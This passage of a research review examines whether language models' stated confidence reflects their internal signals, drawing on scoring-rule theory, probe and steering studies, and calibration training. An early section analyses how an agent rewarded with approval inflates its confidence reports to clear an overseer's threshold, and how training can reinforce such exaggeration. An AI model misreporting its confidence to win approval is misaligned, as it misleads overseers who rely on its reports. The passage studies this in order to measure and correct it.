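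Economists already knew that a proper score can stop rewarding honest reports when the agent is also rewarded for the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma add that the overseer's best approval rule creates the problem. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the reported probability, every agent under the Brier score would exaggerate by the same amount (except near 0 and 1), and the overseer could subtract the exaggeration. But such a rule would approve some bad plans and reject some good ones. They prove that the best rule is never linear, provided that approval isn't so valuable that even an agent with a borderline plan would claim certainty to get it.

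In their example, approving a plan is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 40%, and γ/β is 0.09. If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent whose plan has a 20% chance of success will report 0.4, since the misreport lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04 and approval adds 0.09. The overseer therefore approves every plan with a chance of success above 10%.

The overseer can fix the decisions by raising the approval threshold to 0.7. An agent with a 40% chance of success then loses 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by reporting 0.7, which is exactly what approval is worth to it. Agents with worse plans would lose more than they gain, so they don't inflate their reports to 0.7, and the overseer approves all the right plans. But every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% now reports exactly 0.7, and no later correction can recover what each of them believed. This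 doesn't matter to an overseer who only needs to approve or reject plans, but it misleads anyone who reads the 0.7 as a probability.

To choose the bar, the overseer also has to know γ/β, which would be hard to measure for a language model. Making approval independent of the report restores honesty, but then the overseer can't use the report to decide what to approve.

The analysis assumes an agent that values approval and works out its best report. Training could produce the same exaggeration in a model that does neither. If training lets the model attempt a task only after a confident report, and success at the task earns extra reward, confident reports will earn more reward on average, so training will reinforce them. Developers could avoid this by scoring confidence reports in a setting where they don't determine what the model may do next.

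### Forecasts that change the event

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer controls the event its confidence is about, namely whether the answer is correct. A forecaster can have a similar but weaker influence on events in the world. For instance, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy things early, which raises prices.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the forecast pull the event's probability towards itself. If the probability would otherwise be p, a forecast of q changes it to

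αq + (1 − α)p,

where α measures the forecast's influence. Reporting p leaves the probability at p, so an honest forecast would also be accurate. But with the Brier score and an α below 0.5, the best report (unless it would fall outside the range from 0 to 1) is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α).

With p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, the best report is about 0.77. The event then happens about 71% of the time, so the forecast is too high even after accounting for its effect on the event. Its expected loss is still lower than that of reporting 0.7 (0.207 instead of 0.210), because it makes the event slightly more predictable. With α = 0.5, the best report is 1. The event then happens 85% of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.15.

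Extreme forecasts can also make an outcome less predictable. If a confident forecast that one candidate will win persuades her supporters to stay at home, the forecaster does better to report something closer to 0.5. Chan proves that under either model, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. If an auditor penalises misreports with a probability that grows with their size, the best report moves closer to p but never reaches it.

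Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying entirely on the audit penalty. This works in the model, but the auditor needs a way to tell how far the report was from p. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

A more practical option is to train the forecaster on events that have already been resolved, as Ye and colleagues do, showing it only the news available before each forecast date. The forecasts can't affect those outcomes, so training can't reward the model for influencing them.

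## How far apart are a model's stated confidence, token probabilities and activations?

A language model can state its confidence without being trained on a scoring reward, but its stated confidence usually matches its internal signals only loosely. Developers who add a scoring reward start from this loose match.

Early studies disagreed about which measure of confidence to trust. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al. at Anthropic, 2022) measured the probability that models gave to "True" when judging their own answers. These probabilities were fairly well calibrated for large models with a suitable prompt format. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) studied models fine-tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their stated confidences were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

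The difference probably comes from training. Pretraining applies the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule, to the model's probability for every token of the training text. Fine-tuning with human feedback instead reinforces outputs that people like, which can push the probability of an answer towards 1 whether or not it is right. So when token probability and stated confidence differ, we can't assume that the token probability is closer to what the model believes. The stated confidence may be closer, or neither may be accurate.

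### Thirty models, ten tasks

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from eight tasks with fixed answer options, ranging from grammar to general knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option on up to 200 questions per task.

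Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was 0.135. At that level, a straight-line prediction of one from the other would explain less than 2% of the variation. Careless prompting probably doesn't explain the weak correlation, because the researchers chose the example scores in their prompts partly for giving higher correlations on three of the tasks.

Averaging both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt raised the correlation to 0.48. But much of this was because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, were higher on both measures than base models, which have only had pretraining. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation of the averages was about zero.

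| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Distance between the two numbers (0 to 1 scale) | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.13–0.14 | 0.29 |
| Average token probability of the chosen answer | 0.57–0.60 | 0.88 |

Instruction-tuned models gave their chosen answers much higher token probabilities than base models did, but were no more accurate. As a result, their token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as their stated confidences. In base models, the token probabilities were clearly better calibrated than the stated confidences. The difference in correlation between instruction-tuned and base models could be due to chance.

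A low correlation can exaggerate the disagreement between token probabilities and stated confidence. If a model gives every answer a token probability between 0.98 and 1 and always writes 9 or 10, the two numbers are close on every question, but their correlation could be zero. Many of the models bunched their numbers like this. Models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations, but also larger gaps between the two numbers. Newer models didn't always have higher correlations. The average was 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for Qwen3. Among the 14-billion-parameter base models, Qwen3's ratings were more bunched than Qwen2.5's.

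A model's stated confidence and token probabilities can also agree when its answers are wrong. In a task called Ruin Names, the model has to pick the humorous edit of a famous name, such as "the polling stones". The models were often wrong, yet their stated confidence followed their token probabilities fairly closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the spelling was.

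For two tasks with free-form answers, the researchers used semantic entropy as the internal measure. They sampled five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely the probability was spread across the groups. Among ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage of text. How faithful a report looks therefore depends on the task, the internal measure and the model.

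### A compliment, an insult and a toaster

If a stated confidence simply reported an internal state, irrelevant remarks in the prompt should hardly affect it. The researchers tested this on three models by adding praise, criticism or nonsense (such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy.") before the question.

| Added to the prompt | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
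|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to report the model's token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark slightly raised the ratings, even the remark that the model's earlier answers were wrong, and weakened their correlation with token probability. Asking the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities had no clear effect on the ratings or the correlation. This is unsurprising, since a model may not be able to read those probabilities and turn them into a written number.

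Stated confidence can still be useful. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and chose one by vote. Accuracy was 73% with equal votes and 78% with votes weighted by the model's stated confidence. Weighting can help if the scores contain some information about which answers are better, even if they aren't calibrated.

### Confidence before anyone asks

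A model might compute its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it might evaluate its answer automatically and look up the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two accounts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

Their method relies on the fact that, in each of the model's 62 layers, a token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The researchers gave the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break, and only then asked for a confidence rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The activations at the line break therefore couldn't reflect the request for a rating. If they determine the later rating, the network must have evaluated the answer without being asked.

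The researchers intervened on these activations in several ways:

- **Steering.** As in the experiments on abstention, they added or subtracted the average difference between high- and low-confidence activations, this time using only correct answers. At the line break this moved the rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break it did nothing.
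- **Restoring.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the rating fell to the lowest category. Putting back the original activation at the line break alone partly restored it.
- **Swapping.** They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had much less effect.

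The researchers then blocked some tokens' access to others. In a shorter prompt with ratings from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer had a similar effect in earlier layers. This suggests that the network gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it for the rating.

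Most ratings survived even the most damaging of these cuts, so the line break can't be the only route. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the information could pass through the many tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one. They found a broadly similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But in Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect, probably because the model's reasoning text carried the same information.

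In the same study, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions just before the answer, where the network selects its first token, had no effect on the rating. So the rating doesn't just reflect the signals that selected the answer.

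Kumaran and colleagues describe the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the 38% measures how well the activations predict the model's rating, and that rating may not be a good guide to correctness. The average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The extra information could include irrelevant features of the answer as well as useful ones.

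These results still show an internal state that a stated confidence could faithfully report. The state forms before the model is asked for its confidence and helps determine what it reports. If that state is the model's credence, a report may be honest even when it is overconfident.

### Perpendicular directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue instead that models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

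The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on maths, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for a solution. Another asked how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to attempt a solution. A third asked for a confidence rating followed by a solution. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

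The study measured the model's accuracy on each question by having it attempt the question 50 times and counting how often it was right. It then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict this accuracy, and a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. In the Qwen base model, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

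A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In every layer, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04. Two randomly chosen directions would give a similar value, since most pairs are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

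Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still produce strongly correlated outputs. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. If one probe reads only the first activation and another reads only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their outputs correlate at 0.9.

Miao and Ungar checked for hidden overlap of this kind by extracting several directions for each signal instead of one and looking for the combinations that correlated most strongly. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing ten confidence directions from the activations left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its predictive power. The two signals therefore seem largely, but not entirely, separate in this model.

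A further comparison used a simpler kind of direction, the difference between average activations on high and low cases. When the model was prompted for only a rating, the confidence and accuracy directions became weakly aligned, reaching a similarity of +0.26 at layer 21. When it was prompted for a rating and a solution, they were partly opposed, with a similarity of −0.63 at layer 15.

Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that the network treats effort as a sign of engagement rather than difficulty, and so becomes more confident on hard problems. But under the joint prompt the model had to give its rating first, and the activations were taken before it had written any reasoning. The contamination must therefore come from the request to solve the problem, or from the different wording of the prompt. The two extreme values also come from different layers,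 so they don't measure a change at one point in the network.

### Steering the report towards the probe

To correct the reports, Miao and Ungar built a two-stage pipeline. First, the accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model will solve a problem, and they adjust this estimate using questions with known answers. Second, they steer the activations while the model states its confidence, choosing a steering strength that should make it state the adjusted estimate.

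They found the steering direction by asking the same questions with 11 different notes attached. One told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it not to underestimate itself. For each question, they subtracted the average activation on low-confidence responses from the average on high-confidence ones. Adding the resulting direction to Llama's activations raised its average confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86% at the strongest setting reported, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction learned from maths also worked on the other datasets, but its effect on Qwen was small. Directions from the base models changed the confidence of the instruction-tuned versions too.

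To choose the steering strength for each problem, the researchers tried a range of strengths on separate questions and recorded the average stated confidence each produced. For example, if the probe estimated a 30% chance of success, they applied the strength that had produced an average stated confidence of 30%. They then averaged 50 steered ratings for each problem. On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

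This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear that the pipeline makes the reports more honest. The researchers could have achieved similar calibration without steering by printing the probe's estimate next to the answer. They could also have used the same steering to make the model state the chance of rain. The experiment shows that researchers can predict the model's accuracy from its activations and control the number it writes, but it doesn't show that the model already believed the probe's number.

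Each comparison used to find the steering direction holds the question fixed and varies the note, so the direction mostly captures what the notes changed. It may partly represent compliance with an instruction to sound cautious or bold, and we shouldn't expect it to reveal much about how hard a question is.

### Confident in whatever it said

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that produce overconfident reports. They mainly studied two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

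The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one before asking it to rate its confidence. They kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's confidence and traced which connections in the network contributed to the drop. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's average logits for high ratings (70 and above) and for low ones (30 and below).

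Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections in the network, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and keeping more eventually raised this to over 85%. On two of the three datasets, removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same across all three datasets.

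The researchers also substituted other answers to test whether these components detect true answers. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
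| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A plausible wrong answer reduced confidence nearly as much as the correct answer did, and tracing the effect identified the same ten top components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components produce a confidence for the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

The report could still be honest. Suppose an ideal reporter is 90% sure that Feilden was an architect. She would give a low probability to "politician", "priest" and "board game" because she thinks they are all probably wrong. The same pattern of ratings could therefore come from a habit of endorsing one's own answers or from an honest report of a false belief.

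The choice of cases also matters. Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one sometimes raised the model's confidence instead of lowering it, and the researchers excluded these cases. When they traced the connections for the excluded group, they found that the top ten components were all different from those in the included cases.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, blame overconfidence on a different failure, which they call answer-independence, where the model's confidence depends too little on the answer it has given. They base this on an analysis of which parts of the text influence the rating, and propose fine-tuning the model to take its answer into account. Zhao and colleagues' findings differ from this, although they present them as consistent. In their experiment, changing the answer had a large effect on confidence, but whether the new answer was true made little difference.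 Gemma's ratings also collapsed when they removed the information in its answers.

A model's stated confidence can be answer-independent in some settings and not in others. If the model mostly rates how familiar the topic is, it will give similar confidence to any answer about that topic, including one it would never have chosen. Its confidence could still be reasonably calibrated across questions, because the question alone can help predict whether the model will answer correctly, as the *ConfTuner* results suggested for HotpotQA. But such a rating can't warn the user when the model gets an easy question wrong.

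Subtracting an "overconfidence" direction from the ten most important components made the models less overconfident. On PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, this reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. The improvements were smaller on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The same approach reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen from 0.65 to 0.07 on PopQA.

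Better calibration didn't always mean more informative reports. Increasing the steering strength for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced its ECE on PopQA from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger intervention probably removed some of the variation that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard method that relabels the model's stated confidences without changing anything inside the network, achieved an ECE of 0.008.

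### Does the model know more than it says?

Miao and Ungar describe overconfidence as a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. The probe results make this plausible, because the activations contain information about accuracy that the stated confidence leaves out. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of circuits in Qwen adds some support, because only about three of the ten main components for stating a confidence were also among the ten main ones for retrieving the fact.

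But a system can contain information that isn't part of its beliefs. A statistician could predict a doctor's mistakes from her notes, perhaps because she often misdiagnoses older patients with several conditions. The notes contain the relevant facts, but the doctor may not realize that she is likely to be wrong. The statistician learned the connection by comparing the notes with the eventual diagnoses.

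Similarly, the accuracy probe was trained on the model's success rates across many questions, information the model itself may never have had. The activations might represent only that a problem involves geometry and has a long statement, and the probe could have learned that this model usually fails on such problems. The estimate of accuracy would then exist in the probe and not in the model.

To find out whether a model uses its accuracy signal, researchers would have to change that signal and see whether the model behaves differently, for instance by declining to answer. Miao and Ungar changed only the confidence direction. A signal that probes can detect may not affect the model's report. In the experiments on Gemma, probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence at several tokens where steering had no effect on the rating. The state at the line break after the answer does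 affect what the model reports, though, and the earlier work on abstention found that altering a confidence signal changes whether Gemma answers.

At least two internal signals could count as an overconfident model's belief. If its credence is the accuracy signal that the probe decodes, the model reports something other than its belief, and tying the report more closely to that signal would make it more honest. If its credence is the evaluation stored after the answer, the report may already be fairly honest, and the evaluation needs to improve. Both accounts could also be true of the same model, since the first signal concerns whether it will solve a problem and the second concerns an answer it has already given.

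The gap may look different in stronger models. These studies examined activations only in models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier. In the comparison of 30 models, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability tended to rise with size among base models, but it stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned ones, which are closer to what people use. However, Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability captured over 90% of what they could predict about the best models' other answers. That makes it less likely that those models have much unreported confidence, at least of a kind that affects their decisions. It doesn't rule out information in the activations that affects neither their reports nor their decisions, which a probe could find even though a behavioural test would miss it.

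## Does training with a scoring rule bring the report closer to the internal signal?

A scoring reward can make a model's reports more accurate without bringing them closer to what the model represents internally. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a model states a confidence of 0.95, a probe on its activations gives 0.80, and half of its answers are right. Training then lowers the stated confidence to 0.50 without changing the activations. The gap between report and accuracy falls from 0.45 to 0, but the gap between report and probe doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. If the probe had given 0.50 from the start, both gaps would have closed, and the calibration figures would have been the same.

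### How much more accurate do the reports become?

*Beyond Binary Rewards* used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had only been pretrained, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer had been removed, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. A second copy trained on the same questions with no reward for calibration.

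The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The researchers trained the classifier, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether the correctness-only model's answer was right, given the question and the written solution.

| Measure of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
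|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only model, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only model, token probability of answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only model, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness-only model, classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR model, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

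RLCR made the stated confidence more accurate with almost no drop in correct answers (62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% for the correctness-only model). But most of the improvement on HotpotQA could have come from stating the same lower confidence after every answer. The correctness-only model had a Brier score of 0.37, which is what a model gets if it is wrong 37% of the time and always states full confidence. At RLCR's accuracy, writing 0.62 after every answer would have given a score of about 0.235. RLCR's actual score was 0.21, and only the small improvement from 0.235 to 0.21 required giving higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right.

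Training on maths problems gave similar results. The ECE on maths was 0.26 for the correctness-only model and 0.10 for RLCR, and on five other datasets it was 0.49 and 0.25. First teaching the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, reduced the ECE further, to 0.08 on maths and 0.18 on the other datasets, but accuracy on the other datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

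Another group repeated the maths training on three models as a comparison for its own method, *RL-ARC*. Its maths tests included competition problems, and its other datasets covered factual questions and more complex reasoning. Each cell gives the figure for correctness-only training, then for RLCR:

| Model | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other datasets ECE | Other datasets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
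| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

Calibration improved in every case, but the models seem to have learned different things. On the other datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC barely changed, from 0.53 before any training to 0.54, so its calibration error fell mainly because it stated lower confidence. On maths, Llama became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones but remained badly calibrated.

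*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) finds that training OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, to forecast news events also improves its calibration on popular benchmarks in other subjects. As in the *ConfTuner* experiments, this transfer could mean that the model has learned to use a general signal, or it could come from a general habit of stating lower numbers, which would reduce ECE wherever the model had been overconfident. A rise in AUROC on new subjects, such as RLCR's rise to 0.68 after training on HotpotQA, is better evidence of a general signal, because lowering every number equally leaves AUROC unchanged.

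### Was RLCR's report compared with RLCR's own internals?

The researchers fitted the probe in the first table to the correctness-only model. RLCR's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that probe did (0.69 against 0.55), but this compares one model's report with another model's activations. It doesn't test whether RLCR's report matches RLCR's own internal signal.

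The probe was also weak. It was linear and read only the final layer, whereas other studies have found the clearest signals of correctness in the middle and later layers. Its AUROC of 0.55 therefore doesn't show that the correctness-only model lacked a useful signal. That model's token probabilities suggest it had one, because they reached an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's reported confidence, while its own stated confidence was no better than chance. To find out whether RLCR taught the model to report that information, we would need the RLCR model's token probabilities.

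The classifier used the correctness-only model's text but none of its activations, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA. This suggests that a model can learn much of what RLCR's report conveys there by reading the question and solution. On the other datasets, the classifier fell to 0.58, while RLCR's report stayed at 0.68. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests three possible reasons for this gap: the written analysis, the need to keep adjusting confidence as the answers improve during training, and the use of one network to both answer and judge, which lets the judgment use the representations behind the answer.

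If the last explanation is right, RLCR brings the report closer to an internal signal. The results after maths training fit that explanation less well, because the classifier was better than RLCR's report on maths (0.78 against 0.67) and only somewhat worse elsewhere (0.55 against 0.60). The classifier isn't a pure test of surface cues, though, because it started as a copy of the same pretrained model, with much of the same knowledge.

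The written analysis can't account for most of the improvement in calibration. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. So the RLCR model's stated confidence depends mostly on something it could use without first writing out its doubts.

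### Confidence in rival answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* includes another test that doesn't need a probe. The researchers sampled several responses to the same question, averaged the confidence stated with each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Suppose a model sometimes answers "1912" with a confidence of 0.8 and sometimes "1915" with 0.6. These add up to 1.4, but at most one of the answers can be right, so coherent probabilities for them would add up to no more than 1.

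On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 1. On datasets outside its training, they often exceeded 1 but were closer to it than those of the model trained only for correctness. So the training improved coherence on new subjects but did not fully achieve it.

A total above 1 means the responses can't all reflect a single coherent set of credences, but each report may still be honest. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimate depends partly on the reasoning it has just written, so a model that argues its way to 1912 in one run may represent that answer as likely, and do the same for 1915 in another. But a model that rated only the topic could also produce such a total. If it reported 0.6 for every question about shipwrecks, two rival answers would total 1.2.

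The researchers also had the RLCR model write several analyses of the same answer. The resulting confidences usually varied little. This shows that the reported confidence has a stable source once the answer is fixed, but a habit of choosing confidence by topic would also produce stable numbers.

### An early test for shortcuts

Researchers worried about this possibility before anyone used scoring rewards on reasoning models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The model learned to imitate target confidences, which were set to GPT-3's measured accuracy on each type of problem. Its stated confidence remained fairly well calibrated on new kinds of arithmetic.

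GPT-3 could have done this using rules of thumb, such as stating low confidence when the numbers are large. Lin, Hilton and Evans therefore compared GPT-3 with simple predictors based on surface features of the problems. The predictors didn't generalise as well as GPT-3, and the researchers concluded that it was probably using features learned in pretraining that correlate with its uncertainty.

Such a comparison can rule out only the shortcuts that someone thought to test. Arithmetic suits it well because the only obvious shortcuts are the operation, the number of digits and the length of the answer. It is much harder to list everything about a history or medicine question that might predict whether a model will get it right. A pretrained feature that correlates with uncertainty may represent the question's difficulty rather than the model's own chance of being right.

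### What changes inside the network?

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares a model before and after training with a scoring reward. A correct answer with stated confidence p earns 2p − p², and a wrong one earns −p². This equals the RLCR reward, because 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Always reporting a confidence of 0.36 would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so this model's reports had clearly become informative as well as lower.

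The researchers used a logit lens to see how the model's confidence number forms. This method applies the network's output layer to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. Before training, the later layers converged on high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they moved towards low numbers for many wrong answers and more moderate numbers for right ones.

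The researchers then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations where the model writes its confidence. CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same examples, and it equals 1 if the arrangements are identical. CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. The late layers of a second model in the same study changed much more, but that model learned to write a marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable, and its reward wasn't a scoring rule.

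A large change in what the model reported came with a very small change in how it arranged the examples. This fits the researchers' view that training mostly teaches the model to put an existing signal into words. If the model had built an entirely new way of estimating its accuracy, the arrangement would probably have changed more.

However, the pretrained network also represents the topic, wording and length of the question, and training could have tied the stated number to any of these with just as little disturbance. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it could stay near 1 even if a less prominent direction, perhaps the one that carries confidence, changed a lot. The study didn't use a probe to check whether the new reports agree with a correctness signal that existed before training. According to its appendix, the experiments don't prove that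 the stated confidence is the true probability of a correct answer.

Training changed the model's reasoning as well as its final number. Per token, the model's predictions changed far more at the confidence digit than in the reasoning, but the reasoning is so much longer that it accounted for most of the total change. Some of the better calibration may therefore come from differences in what the model writes before it states its confidence, and the comparison at the confidence digit doesn't isolate that effect.

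### A forecaster with an uncertain reward

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model's reports with probes on its activations. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, predicts events from news articles, such as where a court hearing will take place, and gives a probability for its answer. On 3,020 forecasts, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. Nearly all of the overconfidence was in the upper half of the confidence scale. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

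The study doesn't establish that the forecaster was trained with a scoring reward. Sarfati and colleagues describe its training only as an "RLVR-style" approach. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check grades each output, most often simply as right or wrong. The prompts do state that the model will receive a Brier-style score of −(1 − p)² for a correct answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, which equals the RLCR reward minus 1. But this text came with the dataset, and a developer can train on such prompts while rewarding only correctness. If that happened here, the remaining overconfidence is unsurprising and isn't evidence about the effect of a scoring reward.

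The reports and the probe also ranked the forecasts about equally well, both with an AUROC of about 0.76, so the result doesn't show that the activations contained a better ranking. The probe's advantage was that it gave better-calibrated probabilities, which it had learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. A table fitted to the same outcomes, which replaced "93%" with "70%" and "75%" with "44%", would remove much of the gap without using the activations. Sarfati and colleagues call the overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but that knowledge may exist only in the probe, as with Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe.

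They found larger gaps in two general-purpose models that they had not trained:

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Forecasting training may have closed most of the gap in the first model, but the models and prompt versions differ. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference in AUROC was also no longer clear once the researchers excluded cases where the reasoning already revealed the answer. A much better comparison would measure the same gap in Qwen3-8B, the model that was trained to become the forecaster.

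### The nearest thing to a before-and-after test

Sarfati and colleagues probed Qwen3-8B on maths before and after calibration training. They trained it with a version of DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. They fitted separate probes to the original and trained models, using activations from just before the final answer, and tested both probes on 580 attempts at competition problems. The table compares each probe with the best measure taken from the model's output.

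| Model | Probe AUROC | Best output measure, AUROC | Probe ECE | Best output measure, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after DCPO training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

After calibration training, the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones better than anything in the output, so the reports were still missing some of the internal signal. The gap in AUROC did shrink, from 0.14 to 0.06.

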